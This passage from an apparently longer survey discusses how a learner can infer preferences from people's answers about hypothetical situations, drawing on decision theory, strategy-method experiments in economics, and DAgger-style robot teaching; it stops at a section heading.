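Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent can keep a commitment even with no penalty for breaking it and no reputation to protect. Their standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version on the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* page, a traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops. The driver is completely selfish and very good at reading faces, and he will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. But she is selfish too, and once she is safe in town she will gain nothing by paying.

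Another article, also called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, compares how different decision theories handle the problem, with a fare of $1,000. A traveller who follows causal decision theory considers only what her action will cause. Paying in town can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so she would refuse. She therefore can't honestly say that she will pay, and the driver leaves her behind. An updateless traveller instead follows the complete policy that would have been best before she learned where she would end up. Paying if she reaches town costs $1,000 and saves her life, so she pays even after she is safe, and she can truthfully tell the driver that she will. The driver's question is a query about an unvisited state, and whether he rescues her depends on her answer.

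An updateless baker compares policies in the same way. Suppose a policy of fighting deters a rival with probability q. She gets 4 if the rival stays out and −1 if it enters, so on average she gets:

4q − (1 − q) = 5q − 1

A policy of sharing brings 2, because the rival always enters. Fighting is therefore the better policy if q is above 0.6. If a rival enters anyway, she fights, although she doesn't enjoy it and nobody will penalise her for backing down.

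But keeping the commitment no longer achieves anything for her in that situation, because the rival has already entered, just as the traveller has already reached town. Causal decision theorists regard the fight as a waste of 3 points. Defenders of updateless policies reply that agents who would back down don't deter anyone who can predict them, and so earn less. Both sides can agree about the payoffs and still disagree about whether rationality applies to the single act or to the whole policy.

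### Telling the three apart

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts. In the last column, the rival could neither know nor predict the baker's reply, and there are no later rivals to deter. For example, the rival may have opened the day before the baker bought her bakery, in a town too small for a third bakery.

| Hypothesis | Stated answer | Conduct if a rival hears the answer and enters anyway | Conduct if the rival could not have known the reply |
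|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: she likes fighting | Fight | Fight | Fight |
| Commitment: she fights because expecting it deters rivals | Fight | Fight | Share |
| Bluff: she only wants rivals to expect a fight | Fight | Share | Share |

If the learner considers a preference, a commitment and a bluff equally likely, it starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The demonstrator's answer removes none of it, because all three hypotheses predict the same answer. Seeing how she responds to a rival who heard the answer would remove 0.92 bits on average, because it would distinguish a bluff from the other two. Seeing how she responds to a rival who couldn't have known the answer would also remove 0.92 bits on average, because it would distinguish a preference from the other two. Seeing both responses would remove all the uncertainty.

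These figures assume that she follows her type without error. In practice, sharing after a public threat is weaker evidence of a bluff than it is in the table. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo the commitment, because carrying it out would hurt them both. A baker with a real commitment may therefore look for an excuse to share, such as the fact that the rival sells mostly cakes.

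A learner that can't arrange for a rival to enter can ask further questions:

- **What if half of all rivals would enter whatever you did?** The policy of fighting then earns 1.5 on average at best, so an updateless baker would switch to sharing. A baker who likes fighting enough would still fight.
- **What if you were retiring and this was the last rival you would ever face?** A baker who protects her reputation has no more reason to fight. An updateless baker would still fight if the rival could predict her policy. The question therefore separates two kinds of commitment that share a row in the table.
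- **Would you rather have no rival, or have one and fight?** A baker who prefers the rival to enter must value fighting at more than 4, so her extra reward is above 5. If she prefers no rival, her extra reward may still be between 3 and 5, so this answer doesn't rule out a preference for fighting.
- **Would you fight if it cost you the bakery?** A liking for price wars presumably has a limit. A threat doesn't need one, because, as Schelling points out, nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds. A "yes" is therefore some evidence for a commitment or a bluff.

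Asking these questions costs less than a price war, but it works only if the baker answers truthfully. If she is willing to bluff her rival, she may also mislead the learner, especially if she thinks the rival will hear her answers.

### What asking does to a commitment

Schelling emphasises that a commitment works only if the other side knows about it. Staking one's reputation also requires publicity, because people lose face only over concessions that others see. A public query can therefore create a new commitment.

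Suppose the baker is bluffing when she answers "fight", and the local newspaper prints her answer. If she then backs down and shares, her suppliers will expect her to give way in other negotiations too, which lowers her payoff from sharing by 4 points, from 2 to −2. That is worse than the −1 she gets from fighting. Her answer was false when she gave it, but printing it made it true. A learner that later sees her fight might infer a stable preference, when its own question had caused the fight.

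Public questions can also weaken a commitment. If the baker admits that she would share with a rival who couldn't have known about her threat, rivals have a reason to avoid finding out about it. Schelling describes how a person can escape a threat this way, by making himself unavailable for messages, and warns that any visible loophole makes a threat less credible. A baker with a real commitment therefore has a reason to answer "fight" to every public question, including the ones that would otherwise distinguish her from someone who enjoys fighting. The learner should ask those questions in private, and the baker has to believe that they will stay private.

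Even a private answer can mislead if the learner is going to run the bakery. Schelling explains that a negotiator can strengthen his position by sending an agent whose instructions are visible and hard to change. A baker who would herself share therefore has a reason to tell the learner to fight, because rivals who knew how it was programmed would believe the threat even if they doubted her. Her answer then shows what she wants the learner to do rather than what she would do. If the learner copies it, it will carry out a threat that she would not, and a rival who enters by mistake will face a real price war.

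The timing of the question matters too. Trockel considers a version of the chain-store game in which the chain secretly fixes its reply in each town before the rival decides whether to enter. In a single town, the plan to fight now passes a test of credibility that it failed before, because a chain that is certain the rival will stay out loses nothing by choosing to fight. Trockel argues that the chain still faces the same decision, since sharing is better if the rival enters and no worse if it doesn't. But a chain that chooses to fight by mistake now loses only if the rival enters, whereas in the original game it chose after entry and so always lost by fighting.

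Suppose the baker doesn't enjoy fighting, has β = 1 and thinks there is a 1% chance that the rival will enter. If she seals her reply in an envelope beforehand, writing "fight" lowers her expected payoff by only 0.03 points, so she writes it about 49% of the time. If the rival has already entered, fighting lowers her payoff by 3 points, and she does it only 5% of the time. A learner that treats the sealed replies as choices made after entry will overestimate the value she places on fighting by almost 3 points. To avoid this error, it has to model her choice of what to write separately from her choice of what to do.

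### Whether a reply reveals a preference

A long-standing view in economics is that people's choices reveal what they prefer. In 1981, Robert Rosenthal argued that players should treat a game in which everyone knows the payoffs and sees every move as a one-player decision problem. At each move, they should estimate the probability of every later choice and work backwards. After the rival enters, no later choices remain, so the baker picks one of two outcomes. On this view, if she fights, she must prefer fighting, and whoever gave that outcome a payoff of −1 must have left something out, such as her pride or reputation.

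This view can account for commitments by describing outcomes in more detail. "Fighting after a public threat" and "fighting without one" can be different outcomes, and only the first carries the extra reward. A learner can represent this if its states record whether she made a threat. But if outcomes can include any detail of what came before, every possible set of answers will fit some reward. The learner's predictions then depend mostly on which details its states record.

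On the opposing view, people also follow rules, norms and commitments that aren't preferences over outcomes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people act for reasons and construct their preferences from those reasons and their values. They add that a reward attached only to the current state and action can't express preferences that extend over time, which would include a wish to keep one's word. They suggest alternatives such as formal languages that can describe a whole sequence of events. If bakers in the region think it wrong to open next door to a colleague, the baker may fight because the custom requires it. If the custom changes, her reply may change too, even though she enjoys price wars just as much as before.

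Both sides can describe a baker who fights after a public threat, but their disagreement matters when someone uses the learned reward in a new situation. Suppose a machine takes over the bakery and finds that a rival opened before anyone could deter it. If the machine has learned only that the baker likes fighting, it will start a price war and lose her 3 points, whereas if it has learned that she fights only to deter rivals, it will share. A detailed enough preference would also lead it to share, but the machine would have to learn the relevant detail, which a single answer of "fight" doesn't reveal.

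### Reward or decision procedure

The questions in the earlier table separate the three hypotheses only because the table leaves out other explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of behaviour can identify a person's reward if the learner makes no assumptions about how the person makes decisions. They call the decision procedure a planner, which is any function that turns a reward into a policy. For any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward is, so every reward is consistent with the person's behaviour.

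Suppose the learner knows that the baker fights after a public threat and shares when the rival couldn't have known. All of these explanations fit:

| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Money | She picks the best complete policy in advance |
| Money, and punishing rivals who ignored her warning | She picks the best action at each step |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule |
| Losing money | She picks the worst complete policy in advance |

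The first explanation is the commitment from the earlier table, and the second is a preference that produces the same conduct. Her behaviour doesn't rule out the last two either, though they seem absurd. Changing the environment, as Amin and Singh do, helps only if the learner can assume that she behaves optimally. Without that assumption, the wrong reward paired with a suitable planner can reproduce her behaviour in every environment.

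Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't solve the problem. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner that follows a fixed rule, combined with a reward of zero, is hardly more complex than the policy itself, and no explanation can be much simpler than the policy it has to produce. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the last row, also adds very little to the program. A learner that prefers simple explanations therefore can't determine whether the baker wants to make money or lose it.

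Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify in detail how people make mistakes. This is a conjecture, supported by examples such as the difficulty of specifying exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay. Their proofs are also limited, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. They reply that any reasonable language can express the operations they use, such as reversing a sign, in a few lines.

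They respond to the problem by adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They observe that people constantly judge each other's wishes and errors, and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and a learner might need only a few of these to infer the rest from data. The Boltzmann formula is one such assumption, since it rules out a baker who tries to lose money. But it is too restrictive for the entry game, because it applies to each action separately and so can't represent someone who chooses a whole policy in advance.

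Another response is to learn the planner along with the reward. In 2019, Shah and others proposed learning people's biases this way, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the learner still needs some limit on what the biases can be. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. This would make a fixed rule such as "always fight" easier to explain, because a busy baker may follow it to avoid judging each rival separately.

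The learner could also ask the baker why she would fight. If she says that fighting keeps rivals away, her answer is evidence for a commitment over a liking for price wars. But Armstrong and Mindermann caution against relying on people's assessments of their own rationality, which can change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. Her explanation is also behaviour, so it helps only if the learner assumes that people usually know their reasons and report them truthfully.

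## Laboratory games that compare conditional answers with faced decisions

Nobody can check the baker's answer while her rival stays out. Experimental economists can run this kind of check on a small scale, because in a laboratory game they set the payoffs and can put some people into the situation they ask others about. Some players answer before seeing the other player's move (the strategy method), and others answer after seeing it (the direct-response method). Both groups have the same options and the same money at stake. If the experimenters assign people to the groups at random, any difference in replies beyond chance must come from the procedure. This comparison is the most direct test of whether answers about deviations are faithful.

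Replies count under both methods, so a careless answer can cost the player money, unlike a forecast that nobody acts on.

### The ultimatum game and the two procedures

Most of the evidence on punishment comes from the ultimatum game or games like it. Two strangers have, say, €1 to share. The proposer offers the responder part of it, in steps of 10 cents. If she accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about her own money would accept anything above zero, but many people turn down small offers and so pay to punish the proposer. The proposer doesn't see her reply before making the offer, so deterrence is a less likely motive here than it was for the baker.

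Under the direct-response method, the responder sees the offer on her screen and accepts or rejects it. Under the strategy method, she marks each of the eleven possible offers, from nothing to the whole euro, "accept" or "reject" before she learns which was made. In a shorter version, she names the smallest offer she would accept.

The strategy method produces data about situations that rarely arise. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, give an example from an earlier experiment with 66 pairs. The first player could end the game with 550 points each or let the second choose between 400 each and 750 for the first player with 375 for the second. Only five first players handed over the decision, so direct responses would have produced five observations instead of the 66 that the strategy method produced. Experimental economists don't permit deception,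 so an experimenter couldn't get the other 61 by falsely telling second players that their partner had handed over the decision.

Selten, who had already defined subgame perfection, introduced the strategy method in 1967. His players first learned the game by playing it, then wrote complete strategies, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise. Most later experiments leave out the practice and the discussion.

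### A survey of 29 comparisons

Brandts and Charness collected all the experiments they could find that allowed a comparison of the two methods. Sixteen of the 29 comparisons showed no difference, nine gave mixed results and four showed a difference. They calculate that a split of 16 to 4 would be very unlikely if "difference" and "no difference" were equally probable (p = 0.007).

That doesn't show that the methods are equivalent, because small experiments often miss real differences. Suppose people accept an offer 70% of the time under one method and 50% under the other. An experiment with 40 people in each group would fail to find a significant difference more than half the time. Brandts and Charness also warn that journals' preferences for certain results may have affected which comparisons were available to them.

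Punishment was the clearest exception. In all five experiments that measured it, people punished more when they had seen the offending move. The table gives figures from four of them.

| What the experiment measured | After seeing the move | Stated in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting an unequal split | 44% | 30% |
| Rejecting an offer of 2 out of 10 | 100% | 61% |
| Paying to punish someone who had sent a misleading message and then chosen selfishly | 56% | 28% |
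| Paying a small sum to punish a selfish move | 42% | 0% |

In the fifth, by Falk and others, players who had cooperated imposed nearly twice as large a sanction on defectors when they had seen the defection. If the method made no difference, all five results would point this way only one time in 32. Brandts and Charness still consider five experiments too few for a firm conclusion. In the experiment in the last row of the table, when punishment was made more expensive, few people punished under either method and the gap disappeared.

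All four clear differences between conditional answers and faced decisions came from the 13 comparisons in which players stated at most two replies, rather than the 16 in which they stated more. Brandts and Charness had expected otherwise, reasoning that people would find each situation easier to imagine when there were only a few. The number of replies may not be the cause, since two of the four were punishment experiments. Three of the four were also games that people played only once, so the gap may shrink with experience.

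Brandts and Charness found no case in which a change to the game affected replies stated in advance but not direct replies. In the experiment with misleading messages, people who stated their replies in advance punished a selfish choice 28% of the time if the message had been misleading and 12% otherwise. When people replied after seeing the choice, the rates were 56% and 27%. The strategy method roughly halved the punishment rate, but a misleading message about doubled it under both methods. If this holds generally, a learner can trust a difference between someone's answers about two situations more than either answer on its own.

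### Whether individuals keep to their answers

Most of these comparisons are between groups, and two groups can have the same average even if many individuals would reply differently when faced with the move. Some experiments in the survey avoid this problem because the same person first stated a reply and then faced the decision.

In a trust game by Fong and others, 80 responders stated their replies in advance, saw the actual move and could then change the relevant reply for a small fee. Twelve changed it, six becoming more generous and six less. In an ultimatum game with 60 rounds, responders revised their stated minimum 5.9% of the time, most often when the offer fell just short of it. These figures suggest that most people keep to their answers, but Brandts and Charness point out that people may be reluctant to change a reply. People may also take less care over the first reply if they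 know they can revise it.

People were less consistent in an experiment by Offerman and others that resembles the baker's problem. Each player chose whether to cooperate with the next "generation" of players and also submitted a strategy. Some were advised to use a strategy that punishes defection by defecting. Eight of their 30 choices (27%) contradicted the strategy they had submitted, compared with three of 31 (10%) among players who got no advice. Typically, the player had adopted the recommended strategy but then relented and cooperated when it called for defection, as a bluffing baker would. With so few choices, the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

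### More rejections when people answer in advance

Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, report larger differences, mostly in the opposite direction. In their experiments, people punished more when they stated their replies in advance than when they faced the decision.

The first experiment ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 156 participants first copied out three paragraphs, so that anyone inclined to quit would do so before the game began. They then played the ultimatum game in pairs for 50 cents. Of the 78 responders, those who saw the offer first accepted 92% of offers, and those who had stated their replies in advance accepted 71%. The gap was 20 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 37. Proposers didn't know which method their responder would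 use, so it couldn't influence their offers. At the same offer, the gap was 22 points, and a proposer would have had to add roughly 15 cents to make up for it.

The second experiment, in a Magdeburg laboratory, had 418 participants, with €1 at stake for each pair. Some responders saw the offer before replying, some replied to all eleven possible offers, and some named the minimum they would accept. Chen and Schonger also changed two words for half of the participants, calling the proposer a "dictator" and the responder a "subject". With the neutral words, people who answered in advance were 18 percentage points less likely to accept a given offer (95% interval about 10 to 26). With the loaded words, the gap was 27 points. The nine-point increase is much less certain, with an interval from −1 to 19. These intervals may be too narrow if the calculation treats one person's eleven replies as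 independent.

The groups are also hard to compare directly, because people who answered in advance replied to every offer, including zero, whereas over 80% of the offers that proposers actually made were 40 or 50 cents. Chen and Schonger adjust for this by assuming that acceptance rises in a straight line with the offer, although most people presumably switch from "reject" to "accept" at some threshold. Comparing the groups only on 40-cent offers avoids that assumption. Every responder who saw that offer accepted it, and a significantly smaller share of those who had answered in advance did.

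The gap is largest at different offer sizes in the two experiments. In Magdeburg, people who saw the offer were more than twice as sensitive to its size as people who answered in advance. The fitted lines therefore cross, and people answering in advance accepted the very lowest offers more often. Online, people answering in advance were more sensitive to offer size and were especially likely to reject low offers.

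Chen and Schonger also found a gap in trust, in an online game with 94 people. The first player received 50 cents and could pass some of it to a second player. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the second player decided how much to return. For every dollar passed, second players returned $1.85 if they had seen the transfer and $0.66 if they had answered in advance, so passing money was profitable only when the second player had seen the transfer. An experiment in the earlier survey found a smaller gap in the same direction (12.6 units returned compared with 7.4), but another found almost none.

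Their last experiment was a three-player dilemma in Hamburg with 585 people. Each player started with 100 points, worth 20 cents, and could put 20 of them into a joint project. Every player then received 0.6 points for each point in the project, whether or not they had contributed. A lone contributor would finish with 92 points and the other two with 112. Afterwards, each player could deduct up to 21 points from each of the others but lost one point for every point deducted.

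With neutral wording, players deducted an average of 0.4 points if they knew what the others had done and 1.5 points if they answered in advance. Part of this gap arises because people answering in advance had to consider groups with several defectors, which were rare in actual play. But among contributors whose group contained one other contributor and one defector, those answering in advance still deducted 1.3 points more (95% interval about 0.2 to 2.5).

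Chen and Schonger also changed the presentation here, replacing "group" with "team" and a purple background with a red one. Among players who deducted anything, this reduced the gap from 5.9 points to 1.0. The loaded words in Magdeburg seemed to widen the gap instead. They raised acceptance by about seven points among people who saw the offer and lowered it by about two among people who answered in advance. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but their opposite signs give some reason to doubt that answers given in advance show even the direction of an effect.

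### Why equal payoffs may not mean equal games

The standard theory predicts the same replies under both methods. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I*, argue that this holds if people value only the money but can fail if they also care about what they have agreed to. They call the two games strategically equivalent if every player's utilities satisfy

u_SM(z) = a + b·u_DE(ζ(z)), with b > 0

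Here z is an outcome under the strategy method, including every reply the player wrote down, and ζ(z) is the matching outcome under the direct-response method, which includes only the actual move and the reply to it. The constants a and b change only the scale. The condition therefore requires that a responder's written replies to offers nobody made do not affect how much she values the result.

The condition holds for a responder who wants only money, one who dislikes unequal outcomes, and even one who gets angry at what the proposer actually did. It fails for a responder who thinks less of herself for having agreed to accept an insulting offer, even if she never receives it.

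In one of their examples, two players share $4, and the proposer can offer an equal split or keep $3 and offer $1. Suppose accepting the unfair offer hurts the responder's pride as much as losing α dollars would, where α is between 0 and 1. If she actually receives that offer, accepting is worth 1 − α and rejecting is worth nothing, so she accepts.

Now suppose she has to answer in advance and that merely writing "accept" next to the unfair offer also costs her α. If she thinks the proposer will make that offer with probability p, her two sensible strategies are worth:

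Accept both offers: (1 − p)(2 − α) + p(1 − α) = 2 − p − α

Accept only the fair offer: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

The responder does better to write "reject" for the unfair offer whenever α is greater than p. If α is $0.40 and p is 20%, accepting both offers is worth $1.40 and accepting only the fair one is worth $1.60. But if she saw the unfair offer first, she would take the dollar, so her written answer doesn't match what she would do, even though it was sincere and paid. The baker with the sealed envelope had a similar problem, because the expected loss from writing down a bad reply is small when it probably won't be carried out. This led the baker to make mistakes, whereas the responder uses it to protect her pride.

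A learner that assigns rewards only to states and actions can't represent this responder, because the value of her reply depends on the rest of the questionnaire and on how likely she thinks the deviation is. If she believed that half of all proposers were unfair, she would write "accept".

The theory allows errors in either direction, depending on what people take pride in. This makes it hard to test with the experiments above, which show that replies differ but not why. Other researchers have suggested that an actual insult provokes more anger than an imagined one, or that people think either harder or less hard when they answer several questions at once.

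### The experiment with over 8,000 people

Marcus Roel and Zhuoqiong Chen ran a much larger test. In *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method* (Chen and Roel, 2019), which they registered before collecting any data, they planned to vary both the method and what people expected of the first player. Some participants would read about earlier experiments in which most first players had been selfish, and others about experiments in which most had not.

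Chen and Roel had two competing ideas about how expectations might distort stated answers. One was that people are bad at thinking conditionally, so somebody who expects selfishness may give a cold reply even to a friendly move. The other was that people use unlikely situations to show what kind of person they are. Somebody who expects selfishness may then promise to reward a friendly move, since they will probably never have to keep the promise. Under this idea, as in the example about pride, people are more willing to state a costly reply if the situation seems unlikely.

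The participants, all in the United States, played two games with neutral wording. One was an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, one fair and one unfair. The other was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the first player chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and then the second player chooses. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but the second player always earns more by defecting. The researchers planned to recruit 4,000 people, which they calculated would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten points.

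In *Strategy vs. direct-response method*, a published study of over 8,000 participants, Roel and Chen (2026) report that answering in advance didn't appear to change how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers, but it made them less likely to reward defection or reject fair offers. They interpret this as a reduction in mistakes. People who see both offers side by side may more easily notice that one is fair.

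If this interpretation is right, stated answers could be better evidence of what people want but worse evidence of what they do. In the Boltzmann model, a higher β means fewer mistakes in pursuit of the same reward. A learner designed to infer the reward should then favor the stated answers, as long as it uses the right β for them, while one designed to predict behavior should add back the mistakes people make when they face the decision. But the interpretation assumes that nobody has a reason to reject a fair offer, and choices alone can't establish that.

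### Where the results conflict

The survey found less punishment in stated answers, Chen and Schonger found more, and Roel and Chen found no apparent change. These results may differ partly because they concern different offers. A person who rejects 10 cents out of a euro is probably punishing the proposer, but one who rejects 40 cents may be confused or following a simple rule such as "half or nothing". An overall acceptance rate counts both kinds of rejection together. In the survey's experiment with offers out of 10, the overall acceptance rates were almost the same under the two methods (77% when people decided after seeing the offer and 82% when they decided in advance), although people treated the lowest offers very differently.

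This can't explain all the conflicts. In Chen and Schonger's online experiment, people who answered in advance rejected low offers much more often than people who faced them. Chen and Schonger also found more punishment from people answering in advance in the three-player dilemma, whereas Falk and others had found much less in a similar game. For offers of 40 cents, Chen and Schonger found more rejections among people answering in advance, while Roel and Chen found fewer rejections of fair offers. An offer of 40% isn't quite fair, so the last two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are hard to reconcile.

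Pooling past experiments gives only limited evidence of how conditional answers differ from faced decisions. Chen and Schonger collected 31 papers on the ultimatum game and found acceptance rates of about 88% when responders faced an actual offer and 68% under the strategy method, where they stated in advance which offers they would accept. But only six of the strategy-method experiments reported an acceptance rate, and the two sets of experiments differed in other ways. When Chen and Schonger gave larger experiments more weight, the gap fell to ten percentage points. They also cite an earlier analysis of 66 studies, by Oosterbeek and others, which found that the strategy method reduced acceptance by 13%.

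Chen and Schonger propose that the two methods give different results in simple games with moral content and similar results in more complex games about markets or auctions. This fits several of the results, but their list of moral games includes some that Brandts and Charness had counted as showing no difference, such as experiments on gifts to losers and contributions to a public good. Brandts and Charness found no clear difference between games that involve emotions and games that don't.

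The pattern can also change within one type of game. In 2020, García-Pola and others compared the methods in four centipede games, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. In the two games with symmetric incentives, people who answered in advance planned to pass for longer than people who played move by move did. In the other two, the methods gave similar results.

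For simple games with neutral wording, Roel and Chen's experiment deserves the most weight because it was by far the largest and deliberately varied the method. It makes a universal 20-point gap implausible but doesn't rule out gaps that large with other wording, more possible offers or stronger feelings. The existing experiments also don't provide a correction that a learner could apply to every answer.

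### What a learner can take from these games

A gap as large as the one in Chen and Schonger's online experiment would matter to a learner. If the learner assumes β = 1 and treats the stated replies as actual choices, it will infer from their 71% acceptance rate that accepting is worth 0.9 points more than rejecting. The 92% acceptance rate among people who had seen the offer implies a difference of 2.4 points. A machine that copied the stated replies would also reject 29 offers in 100, while people who saw the offers rejected eight.

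The form of the question can also change the answer. When Blount and Bazerman asked people to name the smallest share of $10 they would accept, the median was $5.00, but it fell to $2.50 when people made a series of choices about specific hypothetical offers. In Chen and Schonger's laboratory, naming a minimum instead of going through a list of offers lowered acceptance by only four points. Schotter and others found that people were much more likely to make empty threats, and to fear them, when a simple game was shown as a table of complete plans instead of a tree of successive moves. The effect shrank or vanished in more complicated games. To find out how the baker would react to a rival, a learner should therefore describe the events in order and ask what she would do once the rival has entered.

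Chen and Schonger recommend a pilot experiment that compares the two methods before researchers rely on stated answers. A learner could do the same with deviations that are safe to stage. For example, it could ask the commuter what she would do if a van drove onto the bridge, then stage that event in a simulator and use the difference between her answer and her action to adjust her answers about more dangerous encounters. The adjustment would be a guess unless the encounters were similar, since the gap varies so much between games. Selten's original procedure suggests another option, letting people play first and asking them afterwards.

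Other features of these games limit how far the results apply. A responder in an ultimatum game needs to know only one number to understand her situation fully, while the commuter would have to imagine the van's speed, the width of the bridge and the queue behind her, and could get any of them wrong. The games also involve only a few cents or euros. Unlike the baker, who has suppliers and a reputation, almost none of the responders had any history with the other player or prospect of meeting them again.

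The faced decisions used as the standard of comparison are artificial too. A responder who faces an unfair offer reads it on a screen, from an anonymous stranger, in a game she knows is an experiment. Comparing the two methods can therefore show whether conditional answers match faced decisions in the laboratory, but not whether either matches what people would do outside it.

In some cases, the stated answer is the right thing to learn. Chen and Schonger compare the strategy method to drafting a contract, in which people decide in advance what will happen in each case. If the baker were writing instructions for a manager to follow while she was away, her written replies would be her actual decision. The commuter at the bridge, by contrast, decides with a van in front of her and only a second or two to think.

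## People correcting robots and judging hypothetical behaviour

The players in those games chose from a short list of replies on a screen. A commuter who is asked what she would do if she met a van on the bridge has to say when and how far she would turn the wheel. People who teach robots often have to give answers like this, and a few experiments have measured how good those answers are.

### Steering a drone that doesn't respond

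Many of these questions come from DAgger, an algorithm that collects corrections in the states a learner reaches through its own mistakes. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, used it to teach a 420-gram drone to fly through a forest. The drone moved forward at a constant speed, and the learner used the camera image to decide how fast to move left or right. The learner first trained on a human pilot's flights, then flew the drone itself while the pilot watched the camera image and moved a joystick as if flying. The system recorded these commands for retraining but didn't carry them out.

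This procedure produces questions about states the pilot never visited, because a good pilot turns away from trees early. The pilot's own flights were mostly straight, with trees off to the side, so they contained no hard turns. The first controller's errors took the drone closer to trees than the pilot had ever flown it, where only a hard turn would have helped, and the pilot then had to show that turn.

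The original DAgger paper by Ross and colleagues proves that with such labels, the gap between the learner's performance and the demonstrator's grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square, as long as mistakes are recoverable. But the bound also includes the error that remains after the learner fits the labels as well as it can. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the labels match what the demonstrator would do and the learner can reproduce them.

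The pilot found it easy to say whether the drone should go left or right, but hard to say by how much. Because the drone didn't respond to the commands, the pilot often turned too far, so the researchers drew a line on the image to show roughly where the current command would take the drone. The pilot also reacted late because the drone's turns were unexpected, so the researchers let the pilot label the video afterwards, at a third of its speed.

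The drawback of slow replay is that the demonstrator can't control any of the actions during the flight if the labels come afterwards. In the original algorithm, the demonstrator can control some of the actions in early rounds, which keeps a poor first policy from leading to questions about irrelevant states.

A person can also label only what they can see. The pilot couldn't tell branches and leaves from the background in the low-resolution image, and hard-to-see obstacles caused about 32% of the failures in the sparser of two test areas. After three rounds of training, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures there, while the pilot had flown more than 220 metres without hitting a tree. In the denser area, the drone flew about 40 metres and the pilot about 80. Imperfect labels were therefore good enough to teach a useful controller. However, the researchers noticed the pilot's difficulties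 informally and didn't measure how far the labels differed from the pilot's own flying.

### Labels compared with ordinary demonstrations

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test of whether labels like these teach a robot more than ordinary demonstrations do. Ten students who were familiar with robotics, but not with the algorithms in the test, taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster.

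Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. In one condition, they gave 40 more. In the other, the robot made 40 attempts, in two rounds of 20, and the student added retrospective labels by watching each attempt at half speed and using a mouse to mark what the robot should have done. Every student did both conditions, in varying order. After 60 trajectories, the robot succeeded about 60% of the time if it had learned only from demonstrations and about 40% if it had learned partly from retrospective labels.

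Laskey and colleagues had proposed two explanations in advance, one being that people would struggle to give the right command without seeing its effect. To check this, they asked five of the students to give five demonstrations each and then reproduce their own commands on the labelling screen. The correlation between the labels and the original commands was 0.60 for the arm's rotation and 0.22 for its extension, so the labels accounted for about 36% of the variation in rotation and 5% of the variation in extension.

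This test resembles the laboratory games in which the same person said how they would reply and then faced the decision. It is the most direct evidence from robot teaching on whether action labels match what people actually do. The states came from the students' own demonstrations, so unfamiliar situations can't explain the mismatch. But some of the mismatch may come from using a mouse instead of a game controller. The students didn't repeat any demonstrations with the controller, so nobody knows how closely they would have matched their own earlier actions on the same device.

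The other explanation was that recovering from the robot's mistakes required unfamiliar movements. In ordinary demonstrations, the arm moved forwards and from side to side. After a mistake, it might have to back away or change direction quickly, so the robot had to learn a wider range of movements from the same number of trajectories.

Laskey and colleagues support this explanation with the learner's errors on trajectories it hadn't trained on. The average error in extending the arm was 3.4 mm with retrospective labels and 2.1 mm with demonstrations alone. But each learner was tested on data like its own training data, so inconsistent labels would also have raised the error. The paper calls the difference significant, but it is only about 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to be significant unless a comparison within each student would give a more precise result.

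Simulations can separate the two explanations because a program can label every state perfectly. In 100 random mazes, DAgger beat ordinary demonstrations when the learner was too simple to represent the labeller's policy, but the two methods did equally well when the learner was more flexible. The robot in the human experiment used a deep neural network, which is also flexible, so judging by the simulations, the two methods should have tied. DAgger instead did 20 points worse, which suggests that the students' labels were at least partly to blame.

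The two methods still tied when Laskey and colleagues made 30% of the labels random. This doesn't rule out a problem with the human labels, because the simulated errors affected both methods, while the students' difficulties with the labelling screen affected only one. Random errors are also less harmful than consistently turning too far.

Training on unfamiliar states can harm a learner even if every label is right. In another simulation, a robot had to reach a target, and its mass was four times greater in one region. The demonstrator never entered that region. The DAgger learner did and received correct labels there, but it could represent only one simple rule for the whole area, and no such rule suited both masses. It never matched the demonstrator, while a learner that used only demonstrations did.

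Laskey and colleagues also prove that DAgger can settle on a bad policy even with unlimited data. In their illustration, a car in a race can take a paved road or a muddy track. Suppose an early policy takes the muddy track by mistake. The demonstrator marks that choice as wrong, but then labels a long stretch of driving through mud. If the policy handles the mud well, nearly all its actions agree with the labels, so the one serious mistake adds little to its total error. In the proof's formal example, this failure happens one time in four if the learner starts from one demonstration, but about once in 2,400 if it starts from ten.

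The human experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed to the 20-point gap, which is itself a rough estimate from ten people and one task. The first explanation matters more for algorithms such as BLADES, whose guarantees assume faithful answers.

### Errors that follow a pattern

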